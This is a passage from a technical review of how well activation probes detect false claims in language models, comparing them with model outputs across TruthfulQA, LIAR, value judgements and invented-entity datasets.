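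Gorbett and colleagues also trained probes on four of the datasets and tested them on the fifth. Of the TruthfulQA claims that two of these mass-mean probes both accepted, 36% were false. When probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, the figure was between 5% and 18%, depending on the dataset. Assuming that half of the TruthfulQA claims are false and that both probes make errors equally often on true and false claims, the 36% implies that the probes were about 57% accurate if their errors were independent, and 64% accurate if they made exactly the same errors. Either accuracy is better than guessing but far too low for a reliable check on misconceptions.

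Gorbett and colleagues also trained a second classifier to find the false claims among those that both probes accepted. It had an AUROC of 0.80 when trained and tested on TruthfulQA, but only 0.54 when trained on the other four datasets. In the latter case, 40% of the claims it flagged were false, compared with 36% for a random selection. They did not repeat the comparison on confident claims with probes from other datasets, which would best show whether the advantage on TruthfulQA comes from knowledge of the facts or from familiarity with the benchmark.

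A probe trained on TruthfulQA loses accuracy in a similar way on other datasets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a logistic probe on TruthfulQA using LLaMA-2-7B-chat. The probe was 82.3% accurate on TruthfulQA, compared with 63.0% for the model's self-judgement, but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets, where self-judgement averaged 63.3%. These accuracies imply that when the probe and the model disagreed, the probe was right at least 68% of the time on TruthfulQA but at most 45% of the time on the other datasets. Training on a collection of more than 40 datasets instead raised accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of task to about 70%. Those tasks were sentence completion, short factual questions and summaries, so the result does not show that varied training helps with misconceptions. Lu's directions from maths and film questions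 give another reason to doubt that it does, because they mostly matched the model's own judgement on TruthfulQA.

### Errors that resemble recall

Whether a probe can catch a false answer may depend on how the model arrived at it. Cheang and colleagues distinguish associated errors, which come from learned associations, from unassociated errors, which do not. For example, a model may make an associated error by completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", because his name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. If the model has learned almost nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston, it may make an unassociated error by naming a plausible city, such as Portland, as her birthplace.

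They had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. To sort the wrong answers, they stopped the model from using its representation of the person's name when answering, and measured how much the probabilities of the possible next words changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they counted the error as associated. LLaMA gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

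They then trained probes to separate right answers from one type of error at a time, using 1,000 examples of each. The table gives the AUROC of a probe on the last token and of the probability the model gave to its answer.

| Model and type of error | Probe | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, associated | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, unassociated | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B, associated | 0.63 | 0.46 |
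| Mistral-7B, unassociated | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Both readings detect unassociated errors well. Associated errors are as probable as right answers, and even a probe trained specifically to find them detects them poorly. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agree did no better, with AUROCs of about 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

Part of the contrast comes from the sorting method. Cheang and colleagues counted an error as associated when the model relied heavily on the person's name, as it does for right answers, so the two resemble each other partly by definition. But a separate experiment supports their conclusion. They trained LLaMA to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its right answers. On new questions, it then refused 82% of those with unassociated errors but only 28% of those with associated errors, about the same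 as the 29.5% it refused among those it had previously answered correctly.

The two types of error lead to different predictions about disagreement. Among the most popular people in the data, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages, 52% of LLaMA's answers were right, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues also report how many errors and right answers their detectors flag at a threshold of 0.5. Applying those rates to 1,000 answers about popular people gives these counts:

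| | Detector for associated errors | Detector for unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of that type flagged | 84 of 140 | 295 of 340 |
| Right answers flagged | 167 of 520 | 39 of 520 |
| Answer wrong when flagged | 34% | 88% |

The last row leaves out errors of the other type. A conflict between the detector and the model's answer is strong evidence of an unassociated error. For associated errors, two thirds of the conflicts would be false alarms, and 56 of the 140 errors would cause no conflict.

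The probe improves more on the model's own answer probability for associated errors than for unassociated ones. The answer probability already detects most unassociated errors, so the probe adds only 0.03 to 0.07 in AUROC. For associated errors, the answer probability is no better than chance, so the probe adds 0.17 to 0.20. Disagreements over associated errors are much less reliable, but the errors they do detect are ones the answer probability would have missed.

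Probes trained on TruthfulQA did clearly better than the model's outputs, although a probe should usually accept a misconception along with the model if the misconception is an associated error. The belief that fortune cookies come from China looks like such an error, since the two presumably appear together often in training text. The probes may have relied on the style of the answers. Another possibility is that a model can learn the correction to a famous misconception as well as the falsehood, because many texts debunk it, while hardly any text corrects the errors in this experiment, such as a wrong guess about the name of somebody's father.

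Cheang and colleagues did not test TruthfulQA, but their sorting method could help separate these explanations. Researchers could use it to find the associated errors among a model's false answers to TruthfulQA questions, then apply a probe trained on unrelated facts to pairs of answers in matching styles. If the probe still labeled many of those errors false, the model would probably have learned the corrections too. If it labeled nearly all of them true, the TruthfulQA probes' advantage would probably come from their training data.

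## Disagreement on contested and undecidable claims

The formula for disagreements assumes that every claim is either true or false, which is wrong, or at least doubtful, for three kinds of claim. Disputed factual claims, such as a politician's statement about crime rates, have an answer, but people may disagree about it or about what the statement means. Value judgements, such as "the law should treat gun ownership as a basic liberty", may have no factual answer. The third kind is claims about things the model has no information on, such as a town that a researcher made up.

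A true/false probe classifies even contested and undecidable claims as true or false, because its score always falls on one side of the threshold. If the probe and the model disagree on a matter of opinion, such as gun ownership, neither is factually wrong. If they disagree about a disputed statistic, the label used to score them may be unreliable. If they disagree about something on which the model has no information, one of them may be right only by chance.

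Contested and undecidable claims can make disagreement much less useful as a warning. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, the readings disagreed on 190, and the output was wrong on 120 of those. If the dataset also contained 200 value judgements and the readings disagreed on half of them, there would be 290 disagreements, and the share with a wrong output would fall from 63% to 41%.

### Political leaning in place of accuracy

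Canavan and colleagues tested disputed factual claims with LIAR, a dataset of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. They asked Llama-3.1-8B either whether a statement was left-wing or whether it was factually correct.

Every method's verdicts matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels when the prompt asked about leaning, as they should. All the methods except the ensembles of principal-component probes mentioned earlier still matched the leaning labels better when the prompt asked about accuracy. This failure affected methods that read the output as well as probes.

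The researchers suggest that political leaning is more salient to the model than accuracy. Another possible explanation is that the model lacks the relevant facts. The wording of a statement often reveals its political leaning, while checking a claim about a senator's voting record requires a specific fact that a model of this size may not have learned. If the model had none of these facts, its verdicts would match the accuracy labels about half the time, and even a weak tendency to follow political leaning would produce this result.

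Either way, comparing two readings would not help much, as with the professor's opinion in the maths problems. If the output and the probe both follow leaning, they will agree on most statements, and about half of those agreements will be wrong.

### Confidence on value judgements

To test the methods on value judgements, Canavan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B and the mixture of maths solutions and political opinions described earlier. They had GPT-4o mini write a question for each opinion, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and make sure that the answer contained nothing that could be marked right or wrong. A good method would score the opinions between the right and wrong solutions.

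They measured this with relative confidence, the share of the total variance in scores that comes from variation among the maths solutions. If $G$ is the set of maths scores, $P$ the set of political scores, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ their averages, then

$$R = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)+\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P)+\tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

Suppose a method gives half of the maths solutions a score of 2 and the other half −2, so that their variance is 4 and their average 0. Relative confidence then depends on the political scores:

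| Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half 1, half −1 | 80% |
| Half 2, half −2 | 50% |
| All 4 | 33% |

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but every method without labels for the mixed dataset had a relative confidence below 60%. If the political and maths scores have equal averages, a value below 60% means that the political scores are at least 82% as spread out as the maths scores, so the method's confidence is about the same for gun rights as for arithmetic.

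The averages are not always equal. In the bottom row of the table, the method treats all political claims alike and only separates them from maths. CCS failed in roughly this way, by separating the examples by source dataset. The clearest example of good maths scores combined with overconfidence on politics is a prompting method that used examples labelled by the model's own earlier answers. So the best evidence here of confident verdicts on value judgements comes from reading the model's outputs rather than from a probe.

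A supervised probe did much better when it was trained with a target of 0.5 for every political claim. This is weak evidence that the activations mark a claim as undecidable, because political opinions differ so much from maths solutions that the probe could have learned to tell them apart by topic. The researchers call this mixture of data unrealistic.

### A third class for claims about invented things

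Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that probes should have a third class, "neither", in addition to true and false. In their scheme, a claim is true for a model if what the model learned in training supports it strongly enough, and false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough. Claims that meet neither condition go in the third class.

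Because nobody can look up what a model has learned, the researchers made up claims it could not have seen. They broke real names into short runs of letters, recombined these into new names, and searched databases and the web to remove any that existed. One such claim is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They added the made-up claims to true and false ones about city locations, uses of medicines and word definitions. The three resulting datasets contain about 22,700 claims in total. The researchers tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

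Their probe, sAwMIL, uses multiple-instance learning, which means that it learns from labels for whole sentences without knowing which words matter. To train its detector for true claims, for example, they proceed as follows:

1. They fit a linear classifier to the activations of every token. All tokens in false and invented claims should score low, but a true claim needs only some tokens that score high.
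2. They keep the highest-scoring tokens from the true claims, provided they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". They relabel all other tokens as negative.
3. They fit an ordinary linear classifier to the relabelled tokens.

They train detectors for false and invented claims in the same way and combine the three into one set of probabilities.

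Conformal prediction then decides when the probe should abstain by comparing each new claim with a separate set of labelled claims. With 99 labelled claims, it keeps a candidate label such as "true" if at least 10 of them fit their own labels no better than the new claim fits "true". The probe gives a verdict if exactly one label remains and abstains otherwise. For claims similar to the labelled ones, the remaining labels include the right one at least 90% of the time on average.

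Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also added this step to ordinary true/false probes and counted an abstention as "neither". These probes abstain mainly on claims that score near the threshold, so they can identify an invented claim only if it scores there. On Llama-3-8B, most of the invented city claims scored outside that range, and a mean-difference probe confidently classified them as true or false.

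The table shows Matthews correlation coefficients averaged over the models. The coefficient is 1 for perfect classification into the three classes and about 0 for guessing.

| Reading | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Mean-difference probe, last token | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary three-class probe, last token | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| sAwMIL without abstentions | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

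Most of the improvement seems to come from training with a third class, because an ordinary linear classifier with three classes did as well as sAwMIL when the end of the claim was marked. When the probes had to search the whole sentence instead, sAwMIL maintained its performance, while the ordinary three-class probe usually got much worse.

Despite its low scores, the mean-difference probe could still be excellent at separating true claims from false ones. A probe that classified every true and false city claim correctly but never recognised an invented one would score only about 0.66, slightly below the mean-difference probe's 0.68.

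Asking the model beat this probe in only one of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B on city claims, where asking scored 0.82 and the probe scored 0.73. But when the probe searched the whole sentence, its average score on city claims fell to 0.08, and asking did better for 14 of the 16 models. The probe was trained only on last tokens, and it reacted to words such as "the city of", which come before there is any claim to judge.

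The comparison may also be unfair to the models' answers. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-14B called too many claims false. But many people would also call the claim about the city of Staakess false, because no such city exists, and the dataset would mark them wrong.

### Undecidable, or just unfamiliar?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models encode a third signal distinct from both true and false. The results support the existence of such a signal, but it may represent unfamiliar names rather than undecidable claims, because invented words appear in all the "neither" claims and in none of the true or false ones. The three-class probes worked fairly well across datasets, with average coefficients of 0.63 to 0.81 for sAwMIL depending on the training set, but a detector of unfamiliar names would transfer too.

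They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites, and they take this as evidence against a single truth axis. But a single truth axis could produce the same result if familiarity had its own axis. Suppose the activations of true claims are at (1, 1), false claims at (−1, 1), and invented claims at (0, −1), where the first number is truth and the second is familiarity. The direction from the midpoint of the other two classes to the true claims is (1.5, 1), and the corresponding direction for false claims is (−1.5, 1). Their cosine similarity is −0.38, far from the −1 of exact opposites.

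Fictional claims could help separate the two explanations, because they are familiar without being true of the real world. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), including Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, tested how stable truth judgements are on 21 open models. For this test, they added claims such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" to the three datasets.

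They trained a probe to accept only claims that are true of the real world, then retrained it with either the fictional or the invented claims also labelled true. To test the models' own answers, they placed 100 fictional or invented claims before the question. In each case, they measured the retraction rate, the share of true claims accepted at first but rejected after the change. The table shows medians across models.

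| Dataset | Answers after invented claims | Answers after fictional claims | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 51–53% | 17–27% | Under 2% |
| Words | 49–67% | 29–34% | Under 8% |

Invented claims made the models' answers less stable than fictional ones did, which suggests that familiarity matters. It's less clear that the activations are more stable than the answers. Each retrained city probe still learned from about 1,500 true claims labelled "true", so it was likely to keep classifying similar claims as true, whereas the model received no such examples. A hundred strange sentences may also have moved the model's threshold for accepting a claim, as changes of wording did for Qwen3-0.6B, without changing how it ranked the claims.

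The retrained probes show how probes can disagree because their labels define truth differently. A probe that learned to reject claims about Bikini Bottom and one that learned to accept them would still agree on almost all the true city claims that the first one accepted. If both learned their labels well, they would disagree about fiction without either misreading the model. The first would count only claims about the real world as true, while the second would also count claims that are part of a known story.

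### Which true claims the readings gave up

Dies and colleagues also looked for patterns among the true claims that a reading first classified as true and later did not. They grouped these claims by their activations, had Claude Sonnet 4 suggest what the claims in each group had in common, and then checked the suggestions by hand.

| Theme | Example | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Rare concepts | Ptomaine, nard | 15 of 21 |
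| Borderline relationships | A violin is a string | 12 of 21 |
| Technical terms | Pseudomonas as a bacterial genus | 12 of 21 |
| Ambiguous names | Lima in the United States | 10 of 21 |
| Medical claims that need a qualifier | Morphine for colic | 10 of 21 |
| Unclear political status | Dededo Village in Guam | 6 of 21 |

This is the closest these studies come to showing that unstable verdicts cluster on debatable claims. "A violin is a string" counts as true in the dataset, but rejecting it is arguably not a mistake. The list also includes rare words and technical terms, though, and someone who knows the subject can decide those claims. Instability therefore seems to affect both debatable claims and claims about subjects the model has learned poorly. The themes are also exploratory, since the number of models that showed a theme doesn't measure how much more often they stopped treating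 claims of that kind as true. Dies and colleagues did not test disputed claims, which they list as a next step.

### Confident agreement without a factual answer

The retraction rates measure disagreement, but only between two versions of the same reading and only on claims labelled true. None of the three studies counts how often a model's output and a probe disagree on value judgements or invented claims, so any conclusion about that has to come from the scores.

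Some methods spread their scores on political opinions about as widely as on maths, and a true/false probe confidently classified most claims about invented cities. These results cast doubt on the simplest prediction, which was that contested claims would score close to both thresholds and the two readings would therefore often conflict.

Confident scores from the output and the probe can agree or disagree, depending on what each responds to. Suppose both label left-wing opinions true and right-wing ones false 90% of the time, with independent exceptions. They would agree on 82% of the opinions, although none of the opinions has a factual answer. If the probe followed something unrelated to politics, such as statement length, they would agree on about half. The first case is quite plausible because outputs and probes both followed political leaning in the LIAR results, but that test used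 a smaller model and different statements.

Disagreement among probes is probably a poor way to separate contested claims from errors, because it can occur on both, and agreement doesn't show that a question has an answer. A probe with a third class besides true and false is more promising, but existing ones learned that class from made-up names or from a change of topic, so they may not detect real controversy.

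A better test would keep the topic fixed while varying the kind of claim. For example, "France abolished the death penalty in 1981" is true, the same sentence with 1961 is false, and "France was right to abolish the death penalty" is a value judgement about the same event. With a few hundred such triplets, researchers could count how often the model's output and several refitted probes disagree on each kind of claim. They could also check whether a three-class probe trained on invented names puts the value judgements in its third class.
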